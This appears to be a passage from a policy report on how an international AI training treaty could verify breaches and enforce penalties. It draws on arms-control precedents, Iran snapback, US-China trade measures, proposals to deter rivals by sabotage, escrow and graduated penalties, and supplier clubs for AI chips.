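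The consultative commissions under the START treaties could decide only when both sides agreed, so the accused could always block a conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses this for inspections, which go ahead unless a large majority objects. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to findings, so that the panel's factual report would stand unless the parties jointly rejected it within ten days. Each party could then act on the report within whatever limits the treaty sets, but nobody would order the accused to do anything. The United States, China and Russia have all accepted the Convention's rule, but nobody has used it against them, which weakens the precedent.

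### How long a finding takes

The next example starts with a tip-off about an undeclared training run. The table counts days from the tip-off and compares a schedule based on the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines with a faster one for AI. The Convention schedule assumes that the accuser spends a week checking the tip, inspectors take two days to arrive, and the Executive Council needs two weeks to reach a conclusion.

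| Step | Convention, by consultation | Convention, by challenge inspection | Possible AI schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser files a request | Day 7 | Day 7 | Day 2 |
| Host must answer | Day 18 | No separate answer | Day 5 |
| Inspectors get in | No inspection | Day 14 | Day 9 |
| Experts report the facts | No fixed deadline | Day 47 | Day 21 |
| Governments reach a conclusion, or the default applies | Day 97 | Day 61 | Day 31 |

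The consultation route is slow because the accuser must normally wait 60 days before asking for a special session of all the parties, which can take another 30 days to convene. The AI schedule saves time mainly because both sides already hold the logs. It allows three days on site, a week to re-run samples in the neutral data centre, two days to write the report, and ten days for the parties to reject it.

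If the tip-off comes on day 20 of the 90-day run in the earlier example (10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s), consultation ends on day 117, almost four weeks after the model is finished. The challenge inspection produces a conclusion on day 81, nine days before the run ends. The AI schedule produces one on day 51, when 57 per cent of the run is complete. To finish by day 51, a cheat would need about 56,000 chips and 79 megawatts, which satellites are more likely to detect.

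The comparison is much less favourable for smaller runs, because the same 32,000 chips can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in nine days, before inspectors would enter the building. Any finding about such a run would come after it had finished, which is another reason to collect the logs continuously.

The treaty could also require a host that misses its day-5 deadline to stop the suspected machines until the case ends. If 32,000 chips cost $1.28 billion and last four years, stopping them from day 5 to day 31 wastes about $23 million. An honest host can avoid this by answering on time, and the accuser could cover the loss if its request proves abusive. Military sites would be the hardest case, because a government might rather lose the money than let anyone in.

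In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, a first step toward having a place to ask such questions. But Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement, so neither government would be obliged to answer.

### Signs that a process is failing

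When a treaty is in trouble, its commission often stops meeting before any party leaves. The INF commission went 13 years without a meeting. By January 2023, New START's commission had not met since October 2021, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023.

How a state treats evidence is another sign. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), Iran cleaned up suspect sites, gave false explanations and obtained confidential IAEA documents that included questions inspectors planned to ask. An accuser can damage the process too. The United States waited more than three years after its public accusation to name the Russian missile, which made it easier for Russia to keep denying the violation.

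Late in a dispute, the accused state often stops contesting the evidence and argues that nobody has the right to examine it, as Russia did over the Security Council's meeting on Iran. The parties may also begin preparing for the treaty's end. In December 2017 the United States announced research on intermediate-range missiles. The INF Treaty allowed this research, and Washington promised to stop it if Russia complied, but it also made the treaty easier to leave.

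An AI treaty's staff could publish a quarterly count of missed meetings, late logs and rejected inspectors. Governments would then have a warning that does not depend on one side's accusations.

### Whether a finding that binds nobody is worth having

Sceptics have plenty of evidence that an accused major power ignores findings, while its allies vote to protect it and its rivals already believed it was guilty. In November 2026, more than 30 countries demanded that Russia stop using chemical agents in Ukraine (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). But many of them already supported Ukraine, so their demand does little to show that the investigation changed any minds. A finding can also be used as a pretext. Iran called the Board's decision to report it a "political tool", and the earlier finding came a day before the bombing, although the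 timing does not show that one caused the other.

Iran's first case is the best evidence on the other side. Russia and China were on friendly terms with Iran in 2006, yet after three years of inspectors' reports they voted to send its case to the Security Council and then to impose sanctions. In 2026 the Board's majority was about as large, but Russia and China were no longer in it. Inspectors' findings can therefore persuade third states, but their effect depends on which states they persuade.

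For AI, the third states that matter most are those that supply chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would have reason to doubt an American accusation based on secret intelligence, since American companies compete with the accused country's companies. A factual report from experts the accused had approved would be harder to dismiss, and would help these governments justify stopping shipments, both legally and politically.

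A finding can also become useful years later. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW sent experts to Syria three times between March and June 2025, and its director-general told members that Syria's obligations and the OPCW's decisions about it remained binding (OPCW, 2025). With a limit on AI training, an offender would have a finished model and several years to use it after such a delay, so suppliers would need the panel's report while the run was still under way.

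## Responding to a breach by suspension, sanctions or trade retaliation

Once governments accept that a state has broken an agreement, they can match the breach, stop sharing information, withdraw trade benefits from the offender, leave the agreement, or use force. The table ranks these responses from mildest to harshest, an order familiar from arms control.

| Response | How fast it works | Whom it hurts | Can states reverse it? |
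|---|---|---|---|
| Match the breach | Months for a training run | Both sides, and everyone else if the limit kept the world safe | Hardly, since the new models remain |
| Suspend data exchange | At once | Both sides, though a closed state loses less | Yes, but the gap in the records stays |
| Withdraw a traded benefit | Hours for rented computing, weeks for minerals, years for chips | Companies and buyers on both sides | Mostly, until buyers find other suppliers |
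| Leave the treaty | Three to six months' notice in the main arms treaties | Every party | Seldom, since a new treaty takes years |
| Use force | Hours or days | People nearby, and any inspections still under way | No |

A fast response matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because the large training run in the earlier examples takes only 90 days. If chips last four years and an offender's stock is evenly aged, stopping all new shipments would shrink that stock by about 6 per cent during the run. Cutting off the computing the offender rents abroad would work much faster, because the cloud company controls the machines.

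### New START: an answer that left the limits alone

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and it stopped sending data the same day. It promised to keep observing the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, in response, withheld its own twice-yearly data in March. On 1 June it also stopped sending notices of missile movements, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests.

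The United States tried to keep the dispute narrow. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it warned Russia beforehand, offered to reverse all four countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance, and kept to the treaty's limits itself. It also kept announcing missile launches and major exercises under two older agreements.

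None of this brought Russia back. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that an American official said in early June that Moscow had refused to change course. Russia's aims lay outside the treaty. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, had already tied any progress on arms control to American policy on the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association.

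Both sides lost information about the other's forces, though Russia probably lost less, since American forces are easier to follow through public budgets and hearings. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists what the United States lost: warhead totals for each base, notices when missiles left service, and up to ten chances a year to count the warheads on a missile. Russia repeated in December 2024 that it would respect the limits but declined to discuss American doubts. Even so, the State Department did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security.

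New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

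The case for refusing Putin's offer was that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the refusal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators that if both countries began adding warheads, Russia could do so faster than the United States. Washington would have given up little by accepting, but without inspections it would have gained only a promise it could not fully check.

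Reserves help to explain why neither side rushed to exceed the limits after Russia suspended the treaty, since a government that can catch up later can wait. The United States could load some stored warheads quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds. A country with many AI chips doing ordinary work has a similar reserve because it could switch them to training. But waiting is safe only if the offender's lead doesn't compound before the country catches up.

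Talks on a successor had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*), but Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is less hopeful, because the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

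In the same declaration, the three governments called state consent a principle of paramount importance and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction, according to Zhao and Sun (2026) in *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen*. The governments agreed more easily on opposing outside adjudication than on any limit.

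### Snapback and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment. Western negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so they negotiated a snapback clause. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, if a party to the deal reported serious non-performance by Iran, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A single Western permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent it.

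The United States was the first to try to use the clause for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020. It had left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members replied that a state that had left the deal could no longer invoke the clause.

Iran responded to the American withdrawal by breaching the nuclear deal in steps. It waited a year, then exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019 and gradually raised enrichment to 60 per cent by April 2021. It described the early steps as reversible. It could dilute the uranium, but its engineers kept what they had learned, much as a company that deleted a model from a forbidden training run would keep what it had learned from the run.

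Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection terms in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments did not think this was enough. Ten days later only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran's foreign minister then said that the Cairo terms could no longer be the basis for cooperation. Iran therefore made a concession under the threat of sanctions, but not in response to their return.

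Snapback got round the veto and gave governments that wanted to act a legal basis for doing so. The European Union, for instance, restored its own sanctions. But snapback could not make Russia and China enforce anything. They still hold that all UN measures against Iran have ended, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). The drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto, but the revived resolution had created the panel of monitoring experts for only a year at a time, so Russia and China were able to end its mandate with a veto in September 2026.

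The snapback clause was also slow. Its process takes 30 days, but six years passed between Iran's first breach of the limits and the return of the sanctions, because snapback could only restore all the sanctions at once. Using it would probably have ended the deal, so the Europeans held back until their right to use it was about to lapse in October 2025. In an AI treaty, a default that restores a small penalty would be easier to use. The treaty should also name who may trigger the penalty, say whether a state that has left keeps that right, and give the monitoring staff a mandate that lasts as long as the penalty.

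### Mutual hostages in the trade truce

The United States and China have gone further than any other pair of rivals in using trade as a weapon. No international court has restrained either of them, although the US Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on for many of the 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Between 2 and 11 April 2025 each raised tariffs in response to the other's, until the American rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and the Chinese rate on American goods reached 125 per cent. China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. In May, after the two governments had agreed to cut the tariffs, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

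They repeated the cycle in the autumn. Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed Chinese firms, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October, in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend these measures for a year, though each side could still withhold something the other needed.

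| Hostage | Who holds it | What the holder agreed or allowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Both | Lower rates | Rates remained lower in September 2026 |
| Rare earths | China | To pause the October 2025 controls | US officials said deliveries were falling short |
| Blacklist of subsidiaries | United States | To suspend the rule | Washington suspended it |
| Farm purchases | China | To buy 25 million tons of soybeans and $17 billion of other farm goods | Soybeans on target, the rest behind |
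| Advanced chips | United States | Sales of Nvidia's H200, in a separate decision of December 2025 | Chinese buyers had still not completed purchases in May 2026 |

The figures on farm goods and rare earths come from American officials, as reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The United States did not impose new tariffs over the shortfalls and agreed to extend the truce, but only by two months beyond November 2026. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) by NCUSCR, which promotes US-China relations.

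A short extension keeps up the pressure on a partner that is behind on its promises, but it also weakens the truce. In a repeated game, a state complies because it would lose the deal's future benefits if it cheated. If it expects the deal to end in two months, it has little to lose. An AI agreement that governments renew every few months would have the same weakness, so a long agreement with small penalties seems better than a short one under constant threat.

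The truce has held down tariffs, but it has also given Washington more to lose by restricting chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption drove the decision to loosen chip controls, and that the United States got little in return. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects policy to fall somewhere between the two. These aims conflict, since a government that trades access to chips for soybean purchases can't also trade it for limits on AI.

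### Threatening to throttle a rival

Goldstein and Salib have proposed the second bargain. In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* argued that Washington's rational response was to work with China. In October 2026 Goldstein and Salib added the threat described earlier, to throttle China's trade to win a deal that binds both countries. Advanced chips and rented computing are the obvious targets.

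The proposal is sound at its core, because a state that expects to do well without a deal has no reason to sign one. It is less clear that the threat would hurt China enough. Chinese firms already smuggle chips through shell companies, rent computing from cloud providers and train good models on fewer chips, as Just Security points out. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that China's internet regulator told companies in 2025 not to buy Nvidia chips, and AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* relays a Reuters report that Chinese firms held back from approved purchases in 2026 at Beijing's guidance. However, the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of servers into China suggests that the country still has a use for them.

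China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Washington would find it hard to keep up a threat if the retaliation closed American car plants within two months, while the harm to Chinese AI might take a year to show. A narrower threat, such as ending China's access to rented computing, would cost American consumers less and take effect faster, so it is easier to believe.

If a state responds to a breach by restricting chip supplies, its promise to lift the restrictions has to be as believable as its threat to impose them. In 2025 Washington barred sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April, allowed them again in July and approved a better chip in December. Each reversal had its reasons, but a Chinese negotiator might well doubt that any American promise on chips would last beyond a treaty's ratification. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many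 in Washington also believe that whoever reaches human-level AI first will win the contest. If Beijing sees the export controls as part of an attempt to win, it will expect them to stay in place whatever it signs.

An opinion article in Townhall replies that talks without leverage fail, citing the 2024 American-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva, which it says produced nothing. But the United States had leverage in Geneva. It had restricted advanced chip sales to China since October 2022, and it did not offer to ease those restrictions in return for anything. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues for slowing down together out of mutual self-interest rather than trust, and mutual self-interest seems closer to what was missing.

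Throttling therefore looks more useful for getting China to sign than for punishing a breach. It takes years to work and has to be paired with an offer.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a much harsher threat. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that states are deterred from trying because they know this. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals' options range from spying and covert tampering with training runs to cyberattacks on power supplies and missile strikes on data centres. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to make the order of escalation known and to build data centres away from cities.

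Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and a colleague at the RAND Corporation were among the early critics of mutual sabotage, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that it probably would not work. One objection is that a state may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so it may strike over a false alarm or wait too long. Another is that sabotage only delays a programme, and the owner can then spread it out, bury it or guard it better.

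Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to learn a lot, because AI companies protect their secrets poorly. In a later reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available. They have a point, since states can already sabotage one another's data centres without a published strategy, and clear warnings would be safer than unspoken ones.

Iran's record supports critics who doubt that such attacks are effective. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, and Iran replaced them. An explosion cut the plant's power on 11 April 2021, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. The 2025 bombing did far more damage, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Unlike these attacks, an attack on an American, Chinese or Russian data centre would hit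 a nuclear-armed state.

A state can also sabotage only a project it has found, so the threat matters only when an offender has been caught and refuses to stop. It does nothing about hidden training runs, which create the danger of a decisive lead. A treaty could make some use of this limit by protecting only declared data centres from attack, which would give owners a further reason to declare them. But making sabotage an official penalty would give every party a standing excuse to probe the others' networks.

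### When matching the breach adds to the danger

A state that matches another's breach restores the balance under an arms treaty, but under an AI treaty it may also create a second source of the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

Let p be the chance that one unrestrained AI programme ends in a disaster that harms everyone, D the loss to the wronged state from such a disaster, and L its loss from falling behind the offender. Suppose that matching the breach removes L entirely. It also starts a second programme, which raises the chance of disaster from p to 1 − (1 − p)², an increase of p(1 − p). Matching pays only if

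L > p(1 − p) × D.

If p is 3 per cent, matching a breach is a mistake for any state that considers a disaster more than about 34 times as bad as falling behind. The threshold is 11 times if p is 10 per cent, and about 1,000 times if p is 0.1 per cent. People may therefore disagree about whether to match a breach only because they disagree about p. This calculation also understates the risk if two programmes racing each other take less care than one would alone.

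If a government has a high estimate of p, its rival may not believe a threat to match a breach, because the rival knows the government would be reluctant to carry it out. Such a government needs penalties that it would be willing to impose.

**Benefits in escrow.** Each state could deposit something valuable with a holder that neither side controls, and lose it after a breach. Let E be the value of the deposit. In the notation of the repeated game, a state complies when

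q × (δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) + E) ≥ T − R.

The impatient state in the earlier example (δ = 0.7, with a temptation three times the deal's value) would cheat even if detection were certain. A deposit worth about 3.7 periods of the deal's value would deter it with only a 50 per cent chance of detection. However, if honest states face a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each period, they expect to lose about 18 per cent of the deal's value to wrongful forfeits, so the holder should return the money when a state shows that it complied.

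Rivals have tied the release of frozen money to compliance before. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Iran gained access once Algeria certified that the American hostages had left Tehran. In 2014 Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments while it kept to an interim nuclear agreement. In 2023, $6 billion of Iranian money went to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, but the United States and Qatar agreed weeks later to hold it back after Hamas attacked Israel.

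China would consider the Qatar case and Russia's immobilised reserves before depositing money in any Western bank. It might prefer to pledge goods, such as chips that a third country stores and releases in monthly lots. Offsetting a real chance of decisive victory would take a very large deposit. If cheating gives the patient state a 5 per cent chance of such a victory, as assumed earlier, the deposit would have to be worth 13.5 periods of the deal's value to keep the required detection probability at one third.

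**Graduated penalties.** The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how villages share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. She found that the arrangements that lasted usually began with small fines and raised them for repeat offenders. Small first penalties suit honest mistakes, and the accuser can impose them with little harm to itself. Villagers can watch one another far more easily than states can, so an AI treaty would need to raise penalties faster. The next table adds penalties to the 31-day schedule in the previous section.

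| Day after the tip-off | What has happened | Step that follows | How the offender ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The host has not answered | The host must stop the suspected machines | Answer the request |
| 9 | The host refuses inspectors | Other parties' cloud companies stop renting it computing | Let the inspectors in |
| 21 | Experts report a breach | The holder freezes the deposit | Halt the run and open the logs |
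| 31 | The parties have not rejected the report | The offender loses a quarter of the deposit, and another quarter every 30 days | The same, and it keeps the rest |
| 121 | The deposit is gone | Other parties may suspend their own limits in stages | Stop, and make a new deposit |

Every step before the last puts pressure on the offender without starting another training run. But the later steps would come too late to stop a 90-day run, which would finish before the offender had lost its whole deposit. After that, penalties could only punish the offender for a model it already has, so most of the deterrent has to come in the first month.

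**Automatic triggers.** The steps in the table take effect unless the parties jointly stop them, as with snapback. The accused party cannot block them, and no government has to take the blame for starting them. Each party would have to write the steps into its own law. A presidential waiver, which is common in American sanctions laws, would make an automatic penalty a political choice again. A mistaken finding of breach would also trigger the steps automatically, which is a good reason to tie them to measurements that inspectors can repeat and to keep the first steps small.

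### Signs of a spiral

Retaliation is getting out of control when each response is larger than the act that prompted it. In April 2025 the American tariff on Chinese goods rose by more than 100 percentage points in a week, and no official could have claimed that China's conduct had changed that much during that week. Replies within hours are another warning sign, because governments that respond so quickly have stopped consulting experts, and probably each other.

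A dispute over a breach may also spread to other subjects. Russia linked New START to the war in Ukraine, and the US-China tariff dispute drew in soybeans, magnets and port fees. This makes settlement harder because the two sides must resolve everything together, although it can also give negotiators more to trade.

When retaliation spirals, governments stop saying what would end it. The United States offered to reverse its 2023 countermeasures, and a penalty without such an offer is closer to a change of policy. Under an AI treaty, the parties should worry if companies start skipping safety tests because a rival has done so, if either government moves its chips to military sites, or if developers describe a new training run as a response to someone else's.

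A last sign is the loss of contacts that survived earlier disputes. In 2023 the United States and Russia stopped almost everything under New START but kept notifying each other of missile launches, since neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. An AI treaty could likewise rule out suspending its incident channel and its notices of large training runs as a penalty. If a government cut those too, the others would have to assume that it no longer cared about being misunderstood.

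## Using a club of suppliers to bring states in and keep them in

Many of the fastest penalties for a breach, such as cutting off rented computing, depend on states that have something the offender needs. If those states agree in advance to supply only one another, they form a club, and every member faces the threat of exclusion without any court being involved. Since 1949, Western governments have run clubs that restrict exports of military technology. Other groups of states have used trade or banking to draw outsiders into a treaty or a set of standards.

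### What makes exclusion costly

Exclusion deters cheating only if the club offers a benefit worth having, the members are willing to withhold it, and a cheat can find few other sources. All three conditions fit into the earlier model of a repeated game. Let B be the value of the club's benefit in each period, w the chance that the members really do withhold it from a cheat, and s the share of it that the cheat can get elsewhere. A state caught cheating then loses R − P, as before, plus w(1 − s)B on average. Complying pays when

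q ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × (T − R)/(R − P + w(1 − s)B).

The impatient state in the earlier example (δ = 0.7, with a temptation three times the deal's value) would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Suppose it also belongs to a club whose benefit is worth twice as much as the deal, and the members withhold that benefit from cheaters 80% of the time.

| Share of the benefit available elsewhere | Chance of detection needed |
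|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 90% | Over 100%, so the state cheats |

Similarly, outsiders join if the benefit of membership, minus what they can get elsewhere, is worth more to them than the burden of following the rules.

### CoCom and the propeller machines

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China as well. It grew to 17 members. CoCom operated without a treaty, using a small staff in Paris and agreed lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others.

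CoCom could not punish anyone, so the pressure came from the United States. A 1951 law let Washington end aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions CoCom had placed on trade with China, and most of the other members followed.

CoCom's best-known failure began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could cut large ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. The sellers told licensing authorities the machines were a simpler, permitted type. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although some of the noise reduction had begun earlier.

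An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They prosecuted only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence. The court gave two employees suspended sentences and fined the company a trivial 2 million yen. The US Congress imposed a heavier penalty in 1988, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws.

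The case bears on AI in two ways. First, a handful of machines did the damage, so a club should guard chipmaking equipment more closely than chips, which matter only in the thousands. Second, the club relied on one member whose market the offending companies could not do without. In an AI club, that member would again be the United States, which might itself be accused of breaking the rules.

### Rivals inside a club

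CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. By then Moscow already belonged to another club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group began in 1975, when the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, started meeting a year after India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1992 the members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

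In September 2008 the members made an exception to their own rule so that the United States could sell nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and kept its military plants closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. Any of them could have blocked the exception, because the group works by consensus, but they gave way to American pressure. India promised to keep its moratorium on tests and to open its civilian plants to inspection. China later agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that a deal older than its membership covered them. Two large suppliers had therefore each served a favoured customer, which lowers w for everyone in the formula.

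The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members set the control lists by consensus, but each decides its own exports, so none can veto another's sale. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members wanted to keep technology from Russia, but Russia could block changes to the lists, so they began to act in parallel instead. In September 2024 the United States put new controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that adopted matching controls.

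A supplier club can include a rival if its restrictions target third parties. The Soviet Union was a useful member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group throughout the late Cold War because both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states. Russia became an obstacle in the Wassenaar Arrangement because the other members wanted to restrict Russia itself.

### Clubs that recruit

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. Non-parties that could show they met the Protocol's limits were exempt. The Protocol took effect only after 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members were already a large market.

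Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, financial help. Donors set the first three-year fund at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade clause with much of this participation. The fund and the arrival of cheap substitutes also mattered, and the effects of the three are hard to separate because they all encouraged countries to join at about the same time.

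The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members write standards and send assessors to review one another, and regional bodies extend the reviews to more than 200 countries and territories. A country with serious gaps goes on a public "grey list" and gets a written plan for fixing them. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on the "black list", and members urge extra checks or restrictions on dealings with them. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 until October 2022 and had to complete 34 action items to get off it. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

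Banks do most of the withholding because dealing with a listed country costs them more, so governments don't have to order sanctions. That raises w. But the system is weak against large states. In 2016, assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it stayed off the list. The members suspended Russia in 2023 but have not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

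*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, models fifteen regions that choose whether to join a club. Members all charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions by more than a token amount survived. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, participation stayed low even with a tariff of 10 per cent.

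Nordhaus's result fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. A cap on AI training is probably closer to the $100 case than the $25 case, at least for the leading states. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is clearly wrong for China.

### Who could withhold AI chips

Few industries are as concentrated as AI chipmaking. MIRI's proposal for a coalition to halt superintelligence development relies largely on this concentration. The table adds China's position and the one important input it controls.

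| Stage | Who controls it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, above all Nvidia | Huawei and Cambricon sell well at home but trail Nvidia's best |
| Chip production | TSMC of Taiwan, in a few plants | Its factories use older machines |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | A prototype that had made no working chips by late 2025 |
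| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Catching up, but behind |
| Refined rare earths | China, with about 90 per cent of world output | Dominant |

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already act together to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, without a treaty. The United States restricted sales of chips and equipment to China in October 2022. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its own controls in July 2023. That September, the Dutch government, which had never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, extended its controls to some older ones. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls to equipment made abroad with American technology. It exempted Japanese and Dutch exporters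 because their governments had comparable controls, which rewarded cooperation much as club membership would.

The United States briefly tried a wider club. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies and partners could buy advanced chips without a licence, while most others could freely receive only limited amounts. The general allowance for a country in the middle tier was about 50,000 H100 chips over two years, enough for one or two of the large training runs in the earlier examples. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were in that tier and had no vote on the rules. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025.

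### The H200 licences

American policy since then shows how hard it is to keep w high. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials would review such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Exporters had to certify that American buyers would not face shortages, that total shipments of a product to China would stay below half of its American shipments, and that an independent laboratory in the United States would test each shipment. The half-share limit is an interesting model for a treaty because it fixes a ratio between two rivals, but it applies to each product separately and does not cap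 the total.

American officials then approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, after requests to sell 3.4 million, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they could carry out 27 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to speed up the approvals. The US government also takes a quarter of the proceeds, which gives it a financial reason not to stop the sales.

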